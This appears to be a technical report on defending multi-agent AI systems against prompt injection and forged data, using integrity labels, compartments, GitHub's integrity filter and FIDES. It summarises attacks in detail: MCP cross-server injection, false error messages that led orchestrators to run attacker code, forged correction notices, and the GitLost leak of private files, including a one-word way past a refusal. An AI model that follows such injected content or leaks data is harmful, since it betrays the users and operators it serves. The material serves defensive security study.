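Unlike incidents, experiments can isolate a cause. However, their success rates are percentages of the attacks that researchers chose to launch, so they do not measure how often agents in everyday use encounter an attack or fall for one.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested what happens when an agent uses several MCP servers and an attacker controls one of them. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from two existing benchmarks, against five servers that handled files, code repositories, databases, workplace chat and deliberately hostile behaviour. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all of them well behind the models of 2026. As a baseline, the agents called the same tools directly, without the protocol. The researchers then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. The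 figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Route of the attack | Tools called directly | Through MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| From one server to another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Prompts written by a server | not applicable | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

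The paper's summary gives the protocol's effect as an increase of "23–41%". These are percentage points, and the range omits the first row of the table, where the increase was 16.6 points.

Attacks from one server to another most closely resemble company A's situation. Text from one server influences what the agent asks another to do, and the agent keeps no record of which server supplied which text. The propagation premise fails for the same reason as in the GitHub demonstration. When the attacker controlled one server, the attack success rate rose from 58.4% with two servers to 78.3% with five.

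It is less clear why the protocol itself should triple the success rate of these attacks. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the increase to the mixing of all servers' outputs in the model's context. But an agent that calls the same tools directly would normally also mix their outputs, so this explanation is incomplete, and the comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence than the absolute rates.

A feature called sampling lets a server ask the client's model to complete a text, and the server can present text it wrote as if it came from the user. None of the three client programs that the researchers examined showed users any difference between the server's prompts and their own.

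AttestMCP combines several measures. A recognised authority signs a certificate of what each server may do, every message carries a code that authenticates its sender, sampling requests name the server they came from, and data may pass from one server to another only with the user's approval. The fall from 61.3% to 8.7% looks like strong evidence for signatures, but a separate test of isolation alone suggests another explanation:

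| Isolation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers at all | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP had the same result as a complete ban on transfers, although the paper says the extension asks for user approval by default. The ban may therefore account for the whole improvement on this route, and it left the agents unable to finish more than a third of their tasks. The measurements also assume that users read every approval request carefully, which the researchers doubt they would do in practice. Simply instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation helped much less, leaving the attack success rate at 47.2%.

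The researchers attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to hostile text in content that approved servers had legitimately retrieved, and they say no change to the protocol can solve this problem.

A server can also change after approval. The sample certificate for AttestMCP is valid for a year, although the design includes a way to revoke certificates early. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, in which a server behaves well for part of the session and then becomes malicious. The switch comes at either a fixed or a random call, so a client that checked only the server's first responses would find nothing wrong.

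### Reports that one agent passes to another

In many multi-agent systems, a coordinating agent, usually called an orchestrator, hands tasks to sub-agents and acts on their reports. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attacker could exploit those reports. In their tests, a user asked the system to open a web page or file that contained a false error message. The sub-agent that read the message passed it on as its own account of what had happened. The orchestrator then took the steps the message called for, which led another agent to try to run the attacker's code. The researchers had altered that agent to record the attempt instead of carrying it out.

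The experiments tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, and ran every variant ten times. For the web version of the attack, the paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Results for individual models range from 2% to 100%. For AutoGen's three orchestrators, the paper states averages of 58% to 64%, but a plain average of the results for individual models gives 67% to 77%. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time in the same systems.

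The best explanation for the gap between the two attacks is that the orchestrator attributed the error message to a sub-agent it had reason to trust, when the message came from a web page. Security researchers call a program in the sub-agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that somebody without that authority tricks into using it. Warnings also failed to reach the orchestrator. In several CrewAI runs, the sub-agent that wrote code flagged the attacker's program as malicious inside the code but reported success, and the orchestrator then ordered the sub-agent to run the program.

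Those models are now two generations or more out of date. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran a related experiment on current ones, using two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 fictional facts and stored a genuine record of each among other files, together with one or more forged records that contradicted it. Most of the forgeries had two visible defects. Each was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and each lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The agent had to answer a question about the fact. In some runs the strong model searched the files itself, and in others it had to send a sub-agent. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, on which the system adopted the forged answer:

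| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads, alone | Strong model sends weaker one | Strong model sends its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, expert's annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not run | 180 | not run |

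The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The top three rows support the paper's title. Delegation did no harm when the sub-agent was as capable as the orchestrator, or when the files contained no forgery, so the harm came from the weaker reader's lack of competence. The bottom two rows, which the paper's abstract leaves out, show that a strong reader is not always safe either. When the researchers removed the two defects from the correction notice, both strong models adopted nearly every forgery they read directly.

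Wang and Mannby also read the reports from Claude Code's sub-agents in the runs with five forged documents. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the forgery's missing reference in all 180 runs. The weaker sub-agent's summary mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The system went wrong in 21 of the 96 runs where the summary kept the warning, and in 54 of the 84 where the summary dropped it. This looks like a propagation failure, in which a summary loses the detail that should have lowered trust in it. The link is only a correlation, though, and with the expert's annotation, dropping the warning made no clear difference.

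In a separate simulation with a longer chain, an attacker misled one agent, which then reported to a second. Five current models served in turn as the second agent. When the first agent had been fooled and the second saw only its report, the second repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When the researchers also supplied the original record, the models made no errors in 780 trials. The first result is close to inevitable, because an agent that sees only a report has nothing to check it against. Company A's agent is in the same position when it receives B's summary without page C.

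The forgeries worked because they looked like records. Explicit instructions to automated readers failed everywhere the researchers tried them. Similarly, in company A's case, page C can cause a wrong payment without containing a prompt injection, because a plausible false account number is enough. Training a model to resist instructions in data doesn't help here, since the account number is not an instruction.

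How a report arrives also affects its credibility. The receiving model accepted the same false text in 102 of 120 trials when it came as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. In another test, adding a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced the number of runs that went wrong from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40. That warning is the experiment's closest equivalent to a low integrity label. However, 40 runs is a small sample, and repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

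In all of these tests, the agents worked for one user within one trust domain, and that user could choose a better model for the sub-agent. Company A cannot choose the model that company B uses to read web pages, and may not know which one it is.

### Labels on the agents themselves

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested labels that described agents rather than data. An orchestrator could consult four sub-agents, each labelled with identity information, such as whether its model came from the same family as the orchestrator's. One sub-agent had a harmful or careless goal, and the other three worked for the user. The researchers ran the 1,890-task benchmark on 16 combinations of model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol.

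The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The meaning premise had failed, because a label that indicated where a model came from affected which sub-agent the orchestrator relied on. Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems.

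The comparison has weaknesses. The labels may not account for the whole increase, because the tasks with reversed labels also used a different mix of models. The results were also rated by another language model, although its ratings matched those of human experts reasonably well on a sample of 96 runs.

Mao and colleagues then tested hiding the labels and, separately, proving to the orchestrator that they were genuine, using a single model, MiniMax-M3, under three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved most measures, but it reduced the harm done by the end of the task under only one program. Proof of identity did not reduce that harm under any program. The harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 under one, rose from 20.6 to 23.4 under another, and barely changed under the third. The researchers' explanation is that proof makes an identity more persuasive. In these tasks the danger came from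 the private goal given to one sub-agent, which a verified model name does not reveal.

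## The untrusted compartment: what goes in and what it is cut off from

Company A cannot check how B arrived at its label, but it can limit what B's summary can affect. Operators who take this approach put outside data in an untrusted compartment, a part of the system where software can hold and process the data but cannot direct consequential actions or reach trusted stores. A's software can then read the message without A first deciding whether B's label is right.

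### Taking in outside data

When B's message arrives, ordinary software at the edge of A's system handles it before any language model does. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the message's integrity level to untrusted, whatever label it carries.
2. Copy B's label into a separate field, as information only.
3. Store the message, and everything derived from it, apart from A's own records.
4. Allow only those processes to read it that have no write access to trusted stores, no secrets and no channel to the outside.
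5. Log the arrival and every later read.

The stored entry might look like this:

```
integrity:       untrusted            (set by A)
readers:         purchasing staff     (set by A)
sender's label:  "trusted, public"    (from B, unchecked)
received from:   B's server, Monday 10:42
fingerprint:     hash of the message as it arrived
content:         summary of page C
```

The first step applies the rule of the lowest level. A always rates outside data as untrusted, so the result is untrusted even when a label is missing, misspelled or unrecognised. B's "public" label would add readers, so A keeps the message within its purchasing department until somebody decides otherwise.

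B's label is still worth keeping. An employee investigating a suspicious payment will want to know what B claimed, and after a year A can compare B's labels with what turned out to be true. But the policy engine should never read the label, and A should keep it out of the text that a model sees. In tests by Mao and colleagues, labels on sub-agents changed which one an orchestrator relied on, and the word "trusted" in B's message could similarly sway a model that reads it.

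Storing the data apart is harder than it sounds because software makes copies. A search index, a cache or an agent's long-term memory may each hold part of the message, and each needs the same restrictions as the original. B's supplier database lost track of page C because it had nowhere to store a label. A general-purpose log can cause the same problem if another agent reads it later, so A's log should record the message's fingerprint and leave out its text. (A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the data, which changes if the data changes.)

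The fourth step has to happen before the process reads anything. Suppose A's purchasing agent reads the bank password at 10:00 and B's message at 10:45. If A's software withdraws access to the password only then, the password is still in the agent's conversation history. The operator therefore starts a new process for the outside data and gives it only its task and the message.

The log matters most when something goes wrong later. If B writes on Thursday that an intruder had diverted its confirmation calls, A can look up which processes read Monday's message and what they produced. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a log that makes later changes visible, as part of a security framework for a personal AI assistant. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

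hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n−1, entry n)

Editing an old entry breaks the chain at the next one. But the chain stays intact if someone deletes the most recent entries, so Metere advises operators to send copies of the log to another machine or to storage that nobody can overwrite. A message from outside that contains a line break could also make part of its text look like a separate log entry, so enclawed replaces such control characters before writing to the log.

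### Deriving the compartment from classification labels

Organisations that handle medical, financial or military data often have software that enforces confidentiality classifications. That software can enforce much of the untrusted compartment with one additional tag.

In enclawed, every process and every object has a label made up of a numeric rank, a set of compartments and a set of caveats about release. A "compartment" in this sense is a tag, such as a project name, that a process needs in addition to a high enough rank. The generic preset ranks data from PUBLIC (0) through INTERNAL (1), CONFIDENTIAL (2) and RESTRICTED (3) to RESTRICTED-PLUS (4). Other presets use the vocabulary of hospitals, banks or the US government, and an organisation can write its own. One relation between labels governs access, and the release caveats play no part in it:

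label a dominates label b when rank(a) ≥ rank(b) and compartments(b) ⊆ compartments(a)

Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a process may read an object if the process's label dominates the object's, and may write to it if the object's label dominates the process's.

Metere's scheme has no tag for outside data, but A can add one. Suppose A puts the tag UNTRUSTED on everything that arrives from outside and on every process that is to read it. A process of rank 1 with this tag may write to an object o only if

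rank(o) ≥ 1 and {UNTRUSTED} ⊆ compartments(o)

The second condition fails for every object without the tag, however high its rank. A's list of approved suppliers has no tag, so the process cannot change it. A process without the tag cannot read B's message, because {UNTRUSTED} is not a subset of the empty set.

Contamination therefore cannot reach an untagged object, however many steps the chain has. If an object has the tag, every process that reads it must have the tag, and so must every object that such a process writes to. By induction, every object in the chain has the tag. Biba's proof about chains of reads and writes has the same form. Combined data also keeps the tag, because its label takes the higher rank and the union of the tags. In effect, A treats the outside origin of data as a secret and uses the machinery for secrets to stop it leaking into ordinary files.

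A could create several integrity levels by adding more tags. For example, data from suppliers might get the tag UNTRUSTED, and web pages might get both UNTRUSTED and WEB. A process with only the tag UNTRUSTED could read messages from suppliers but not web pages.

The next table applies the rules to a process at INTERNAL rank with the tag UNTRUSTED:

| Object | Rank | Tags | May the process read it? | May it write to it? |
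|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's message | INTERNAL | UNTRUSTED | yes | yes |
| Approved supplier list | INTERNAL | none | yes | no |
| Published price list | PUBLIC | none | yes | no |
| Bank password | CONFIDENTIAL | none | no | no |
| Supplier contracts | INTERNAL | CONTRACTS | no | no |

The tag stops the process from changing A's records, but as the column for reading shows, the process can still read any untagged record at or below its own rank. An instruction hidden in B's message could tell the model to collect internal documents, and the attack would then need only a way to send them out.

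The write rule blocks that last step only if the outgoing channel is an object with a suitable label, and many channels have no label. For example, search queries and the web addresses a program fetches can carry text to another company. A label can also be unsuitable. An administrator might give the mail connection to B the rank INTERNAL, because staff send B internal documents, and the tag UNTRUSTED, because B is outside the company. The connection's label then dominates the process's, and the rule permits the leak. A therefore has to close the outgoing channels separately.

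Cutting off network access takes controls at more than one level. Enclawed replaces the function that programs use for web requests with one that checks each destination against a list of approved hosts, and adds the same check to lower-level network connections. Metere notes that a program could still get around both checks by starting a separate web-fetching program such as curl, or by using compiled code that calls the operating system directly. He tells operators of high-security systems to add controls in the operating system's kernel.

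A can also reduce what the process can read. One method, shown in the last row of the table, is to tag A's own sensitive records. Another is to run the process at PUBLIC rank, but then it can't read B's message unless A also stores the message as PUBLIC. The lower rank also makes it harder to give the process work, because a planning agent at INTERNAL rank isn't allowed to write to a PUBLIC object and so couldn't leave an instruction where the process can read it. An administrator would have to set the task in advance or authorise the release of each instruction.

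Items inside the compartment are not protected from each other. According to the first row of the table, the process may overwrite B's original message, and it could also overwrite one from another supplier, D. The fingerprint in the log would reveal the change. To stop a process that handles B's messages from reading or changing D's, A can add a tag for each source, such as FROM-B and FROM-D. This works because neither {UNTRUSTED, FROM-B} nor {UNTRUSTED, FROM-D} contains the other.

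### What enclawed leaves to its operators

Metere deliberately left out integrity. He compares several access-control models and picks Bell–LaPadula because, in the businesses he has in mind, unauthorised disclosure is a greater risk than unauthorised changes. He lists Biba's integrity model as "complementary, future work" and expects that a later version could add it without changing the existing labels. For now, a stranger's web page and A's own published price list would both be PUBLIC, and nothing in the label would distinguish them.

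Enclawed can filter text from chat messages, retrieved documents or tools before it reaches a model. The filter can remove invisible characters, mark lines that imitate a change of speaker and neutralise markers that would end a quotation early. Metere says this is not a complete defence against prompt injection. The filter would also leave page C's account number unchanged, whether it was right or wrong.

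The paper has no rule for data labels that another organisation assigned, although a separate mechanism checks signed clearances for servers. The operator must supply a way to make transfers between security zones, for which the paper suggests a one-way hardware link, a file-transfer appliance or a queue for manual review. The operator must also link each session to a person's clearance. The framework passes all 356 of its own tests in about a second, which is evidence that the code follows its specification, but the tests do not measure how an agent with a language model behaves under attack.

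### Integrity filtering at GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which anyone with a GitHub account can use, has built-in integrity levels. The maintainers of a software project describe a task, such as sorting new issues, in plain English, and a coding agent carries it out on GitHub's automation service. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October 2026, after previews in February and June.

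*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains the reasons for the design. A maintainer who sees spam in a discussion deletes it and moves on, but most agents give every comment equal weight. Scanning for malicious wording helps only partly, because attackers rephrase their text or split it across several fields. GitHub's filter therefore checks who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has vetted it, rather than how it is worded.

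GitHub's documentation sets out five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the project's main branch, by any author |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository (not from a copy of it); everything in private repositories; trusted bots |
| unapproved | Items by outside contributors, including people contributing to the project for the first time |
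| none | Everything else, including items by people with no link to the project |
| blocked | Items by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

All of this information comes from GitHub's own records, so a stranger cannot raise an issue's level by writing "approved" in its text. Merging is a form of endorsement, since somebody with authority over the project has accepted the change. But a reviewer who checks that code works may overlook a comment in it aimed at a language model.

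A setting called min-integrity determines what the agent sees. Suppose the maintainers set it to "approved" and the agent asks for the open issues. GitHub's server returns ten, three of them from strangers. The gateway between the server and the agent works out the level of each issue, removes the three from strangers and passes on the other seven. It logs each removal with the tool call, the author, the author's relationship to the project and the reason.

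Maintainers can override the level of particular items. The gateway takes the level from the table as a starting point and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the maintainers have blocked the author, the level is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the level is at least approved.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is at least approved.
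5. Otherwise, the level stays as it was.

The order favours caution, because a refusal label overrides both an approval label and an author's trusted status.

Public repositories use the "approved" setting by default. Private repositories have no filter by default, and setting one to "approved" would not exclude any author, because every item in a private repository already counts as approved unless a maintainer has blocked its author or given the item a refusal label.

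These settings are based on a model called decentralised information flow control, in which labels are sets of tags. A component called a guard, which contains the GitHub-specific logic, attaches the tags. A simpler component then compares the sets without interpreting the tags, so GitHub can add other data sources by writing new guards. For integrity, an agent may read an item only if the item has all the tags the agent's minimum requires.

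GitHub's integrity tags mark data as trusted, while the UNTRUSTED tag marks it as untrusted, so the two systems treat untagged data differently. If a web page enters A's system by a route that the intake software doesn't cover, it has no UNTRUSTED tag, and the classification rules treat it as trusted. Under GitHub's rule, an item without tags fails any minimum that requires one. Tags that mark trust are therefore safer for an operator who cannot be sure of covering every route into the system. An operator who has only classification software can partly compensate by refusing to store any object without an explicit decision on whether to tag it UNTRUSTED.

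Trust levels based on authorship may still not reflect where the text came from. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments will count as approved. A stranger's text can also gain trust without a break-in. Dependabot, a bot on GitHub's built-in trusted list, proposes updates to the outside software a project uses, and its pull requests often include release notes by that software's developers. Those notes then get the bot's trust level.

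### Read-only agents and staged writes

The filter controls what goes into the agent, and a feature called safe outputs controls what comes out. By default, the agent can read the repository but not change it. To post a comment or alter a file, it submits a proposal. According to Rojas, a threat-detection job scans the proposed changes, and a separate job then applies them. The workflow's author can also require a person's approval before any job writes. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall.

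This arrangement resembles the fourth step of the intake procedure. An agent that has read a malicious issue holds no credential for changing the code, so an injected instruction can at most lead it to propose a change. Company A could divide its purchasing system in the same way. One program would read B's message and draft a change of bank details, and another, with access to the supplier records, would apply the change after a check.

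InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permission or add custom jobs. Staging restricts the kinds of action an agent can cause more reliably than their content. If a workflow allows comments, a comment containing a secret is still an allowed kind of action, and only the scan or a human reviewer could stop it.

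### GitLost

In July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security, a company that sells security products for AI agents, published an attack on this system. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with four settings:

- It started whenever somebody, or some program, assigned an issue to a person.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

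The researchers posted an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated rule assigned the issue, so the workflow started without a maintainer having to read it. The agent then fetched README.md from the public repository and from a private one, and posted the contents of both files in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi found that adding the word "Additionally" to the request made the model reword its answer instead of refusing. He does not give a success rate. The researchers used their own repositories, so the attack shows that the leak was possible but not that anyone had suffered one.

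The attack used the gap in the classification rules. The agent read a stranger's text while it had access to private files and a channel that the public could read, and it didn't need to change any trusted record. Forkast calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A firewall might not have helped, because the data left through GitHub itself, which the agent had to be able to reach.

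The integrity filter could have stopped the attack only by keeping the issue away from the agent. At the "approved" setting, the gateway would have removed a stranger's issue from any results it passed on. Levi's list of settings does not mention a minimum level, and a workflow that answers public issues has little use for one as strict as "approved". GitHub's documentation suggests "unapproved" for sorting the community's issues and "none" for detecting spam. It warns maintainers who choose "none" not to apply the agent's outputs directly without review. The workflow in GitLost posted its comment without review.

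Noma informed GitHub before publishing, according to IT Magazine's *GitLost*. Press accounts differ on what GitHub did next. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* states that GitHub had yet to document the flaw. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued neither a security advisory nor a public statement. Both could be right if GitHub updated the documentation between the two articles. GitHub Next's article on the filter does not discuss GitLost, but it acknowledges the underlying weakness, that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". At the time of that article, the system recorded which private repositories an agent's data came from but did not yet act on this information.

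The Next Web also reports Noma's view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code. That is plausible for the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue, but the leak is a different matter. Under the write rule in GitHub Next's own article, an agent may write to a place only if the place's secrecy label includes every tag on the agent's label. In GitLost, the comparison would have been:

agent's label = {private repository}

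label of a public issue = {}

The public issue lacks the tag, so the rule would have blocked the comment even though the model had been fooled. GitHub still had to enforce the rule. Rojas reports that the general release added enclaves, isolated areas designed to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. He gives no test results and does not connect the change to GitLost.

Noma's advice to operators, as listed in IT Magazine, includes giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they may post in public. Either measure would have been enough here. Without access to the private repository, the agent would have had nothing secret to post. If a maintainer had reviewed its reply before it was posted, they could have noticed the private file.

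### Filtering data out or holding it apart

GitHub's filter removes low-integrity items, whereas a compartment keeps them and restricts whatever reads them. Filtering is simpler to run because the operator only picks a minimum integrity level and needs no separate process to read the outside data. It suits an agent that doesn't need strangers' text. GitHub Next recommends the "merged" setting for agents that review or restructure code, so that they see only reviewed material.

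Filtering can remove useful information. A serious bug report, for example, may come from a first-time contributor. In A's case, a strict filter would drop B's message, and the purchasing agent would go on paying the old account. That would be right if page C was false. But if B really had changed banks, the payment might fail, and if the message had been a warning about fraud, A would have missed it.

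Filtering can also mislead an agent about what exists. GitHub's gateway removes items from a list without notifying the agent. An agent checking a new bug report for duplicates could conclude that there are none because the gateway had removed a stranger's earlier report of the same bug. Maintainers can find the missing items in the log, but the agent's answer gives them no reason to look. The gateway could reduce this problem by reporting the number of removed items to the agent, without passing on any of their text.

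The filter does not restrict the messages it lets through, so if it misclassifies an author, the other defences have to limit the damage. A compartment depends less on judging sources correctly, because its restrictions apply to honest and malicious messages alike. A's isolated process can extract the new account number from B's message, and an attacker behind page C gains nothing just from having the page read.

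Isolation also blocks useful results. Anything the isolated process writes is tagged UNTRUSTED, so the program that makes payments cannot read even a correct and harmless answer. Each release requires endorsement, which somebody has to authorise. If A receives hundreds of supplier messages a day, most of them delivery dates and routine invoices, a compartment without a quick way to release results would bring purchasing to a halt.

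Many operators will want both methods. A project could filter strangers' text out of what its code-editing agent reads, and have a separate agent with no access to private repositories read and sort all the issues.

### Exemptions for convenience

Operators make exceptions when restrictions hold up the work. An administrator at A who has released forty harmless messages from B may decide to take B out of the compartment. Every page that B's agent summarises, including page C, then reaches A's purchasing agent directly, so A is back to accepting B's label.

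GitHub's several kinds of exemption differ in how much they let through. An approval label covers one item, while an entry on the list of trusted users covers everything the account posts until somebody removes the entry, including anything an attacker posts after taking over the account. GitHub's documentation suggests such entries for contractors and partner developers, whose work for a project usually has an end date. The documented entry is only a user name, with no field for an expiry date.

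A shared list of trusted users can extend an exemption further than intended. An organisation can keep one list for all its workflows, and the software adds it to each workflow's own list. If a maintainer adds a contractor to the shared list so that the issue-sorting agent can read the contractor's reports, the code-editing agent will also treat the contractor's text as approved. A workflow can then exclude the contractor only by blocking the account or having someone put refusal labels on individual items.

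Projects can turn on a feature that lets maintainers approve an item with an emoji. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from a qualified maintainer then raises a comment to approved. This makes endorsement quick, but people also use hearts to thank somebody or to agree with an opinion. A maintainer who does so may unintentionally give an agent permission to read the comment. A project can avoid the confusion by choosing an emoji its members rarely use for anything else, such as the rocket.

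Scripts that run before the agent are another weak point. GitHub filters their requests too, but only by the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. The filter ignores the list of blocked users because the software reads that list only after the filter has started. If maintainers have blocked a colleague's account because an attacker took it over, a setup script could still fetch the attacker's comments and save them in a file that the agent reads later. Maintainers can also turn the filter off with a single setting, which GitHub describes as an escape hatch for scripts that need unfiltered access.

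Narrow exemptions are safer, but they still need to be tied to the exact text that somebody approved. GitHub's published rules for approval labels are based on an item's author and labels, and don't include a check for whether the text has changed since a maintainer added the label. Unless another part of the system catches the change, a stranger could post a harmless issue, wait for approval and then edit it. Company A can prevent this in its own compartment by tying each approval to the fingerprint in the log, so that changing even one digit of the account number voids the approval.

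## Reading data in the compartment and releasing results from it

To get any benefit from B's message, company A has to let some results out of the compartment. It can restrict a result to a form that does little harm, or check the result and then endorse it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

The software developer Willison (2023) proposed the usual design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One language model plans the work and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A second, quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, stores text in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names.

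Willison's example is an assistant that summarises an email. For A's purchasing agent, the steps could be:

1. An employee asks the agent to deal with the latest message from B.
2. The planning model requests the message. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and reports only that $VAR1 exists.
3. The planning model asks for $VAR1 to be sorted into one of five categories: invoice, delivery date, change of bank details, question or other.
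4. The quarantined model reads the message and answers "change of bank details". The controller checks that this is exactly one of the five categories and passes it on.
5. The planning model asks for the new account number. The controller stores the quarantined model's answer as $VAR2.
6. The planning model requests a draft change to B's record, with $VAR2 as the account number, and the controller fills in the digits.

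A prompt injection in the message can mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools. The planning model has tools but receives only a category and two variable names. Free text has to stay in a variable because a misled model may repeat the injected instruction in its answer. Willison makes an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list, as in step 4.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that shows a variable's contents to the planning model undoes the protection. Users are still exposed because the controller eventually shows them text that an attacker may have shaped, which might persuade someone to paste private data into a web site.

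### What an attacker can do through each kind of answer

Suppose an attacker wrote page C and has full control over what the quarantined model answers. The form of the answer then limits the damage:

| Form of the answer | Possible values | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 (1 bit) | Reverse the answer |
| One of five categories | 5 (about 2.3 bits) | Choose which of A's five procedures handles the message |
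| Account number with 18 free digits | 10¹⁸ (about 60 bits) | Name the attacker's own account |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Any of these, and also address instructions or arguments to whoever reads the text |

The number of bits in an answer is only a rough guide to the danger of releasing it. If A's question is "Does this message announce new bank details?", a false answer leads A to make an unnecessary check or skip a needed one. If the question is "Should A pay the new account?", a false one-bit answer is enough to misdirect the payment. Willison describes a design in which sub-agents each read one file and answer whether it is an invoice from this month. The main agent then sends the chosen files to the accounting department, so a "yes" is enough to send a forged invoice there.

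An account number leaves no room for a sentence such as "ignore your previous instructions", so it can safely pass through a model. It can still be the wrong number. Suppose A accepts only numbers whose check digits make the whole number leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, a rule like the one for international account numbers. About one random number in 97 would pass, so the test catches most typing errors. But an attacker with a real bank account has a number that the bank issued with correct check digits:

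P(pass | B's account) = P(pass | attacker's account) = 1

Since both numbers are certain to pass, the result gives A no evidence about whose account it is.

### How FIDES hides and checks data

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, combines the Dual LLM pattern with labels. Willison's controller hides all outside content from the planning model. FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's current label, and hides the field only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If A's own mail server supplied the date of B's message, the planning model receives the date and a variable name in place of the message text.

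The planning model has two tools for handling hidden text. The first sends a question about some variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The second adds a variable's contents to the conversation, and their label then applies to everything that follows.

Because the text stays hidden, a tool call and its arguments can have different labels. A payment that the employee requested might look like this:

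```
pay invoice                    trusted
  supplier:  B                 trusted
  amount:    from A's order    trusted
  account:   $VAR2             untrusted
```

The policy engine can set a separate rule for each argument in a tool call. For a chat message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text. The engine should refuse a payment if the account number is untrusted.

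The policies in the researchers' benchmark would have allowed it. Their rule for sending money checks the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. This stops an injected instruction from starting a payment, but a false account number can still redirect a payment the user wanted. An operator who copies the benchmark's policies would leave A exposed to page C.

FIDES can also record the form of an answer in its label. The forms have an order based on how much information they can carry:

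yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy may then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a consequential action while refusing untrusted free text. However, the rule for combining labels does not count answers. Twenty yes/no answers together still have the label "yes/no", although they can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, cases. Sixty would be enough to encode the account number. An operator therefore also needs to limit how many questions the planning model may ask about one piece of outside data.

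### Benchmark results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and workplace chat. To measure security, they paired each task with every attack available in the same setting. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. These are the numbers of successful attacks with GPT-4o, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly:

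| Design | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that first discards tools the task does not need | 20 | not tested |
| Agent that can never open its variables | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The paper's introduction states that, without policy checks, every design let attacks through, but the paper's own count for the agent with sealed variables is zero. FIDES let 21 attacks through because, without the checks, the model could open a variable and follow instructions it found there.

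Two of the researchers' choices made the zeros in the last column easier to reach. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly, whereas an operator would have to label data without knowing where attacks will come from. They also did not count attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular place to visit. An attack that only made A's agent report page C's account number to an employee would be of the same kind.

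The checks also stop legitimate work. The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with o1, the stronger of the two models tested, when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Bank | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Workplace chat | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
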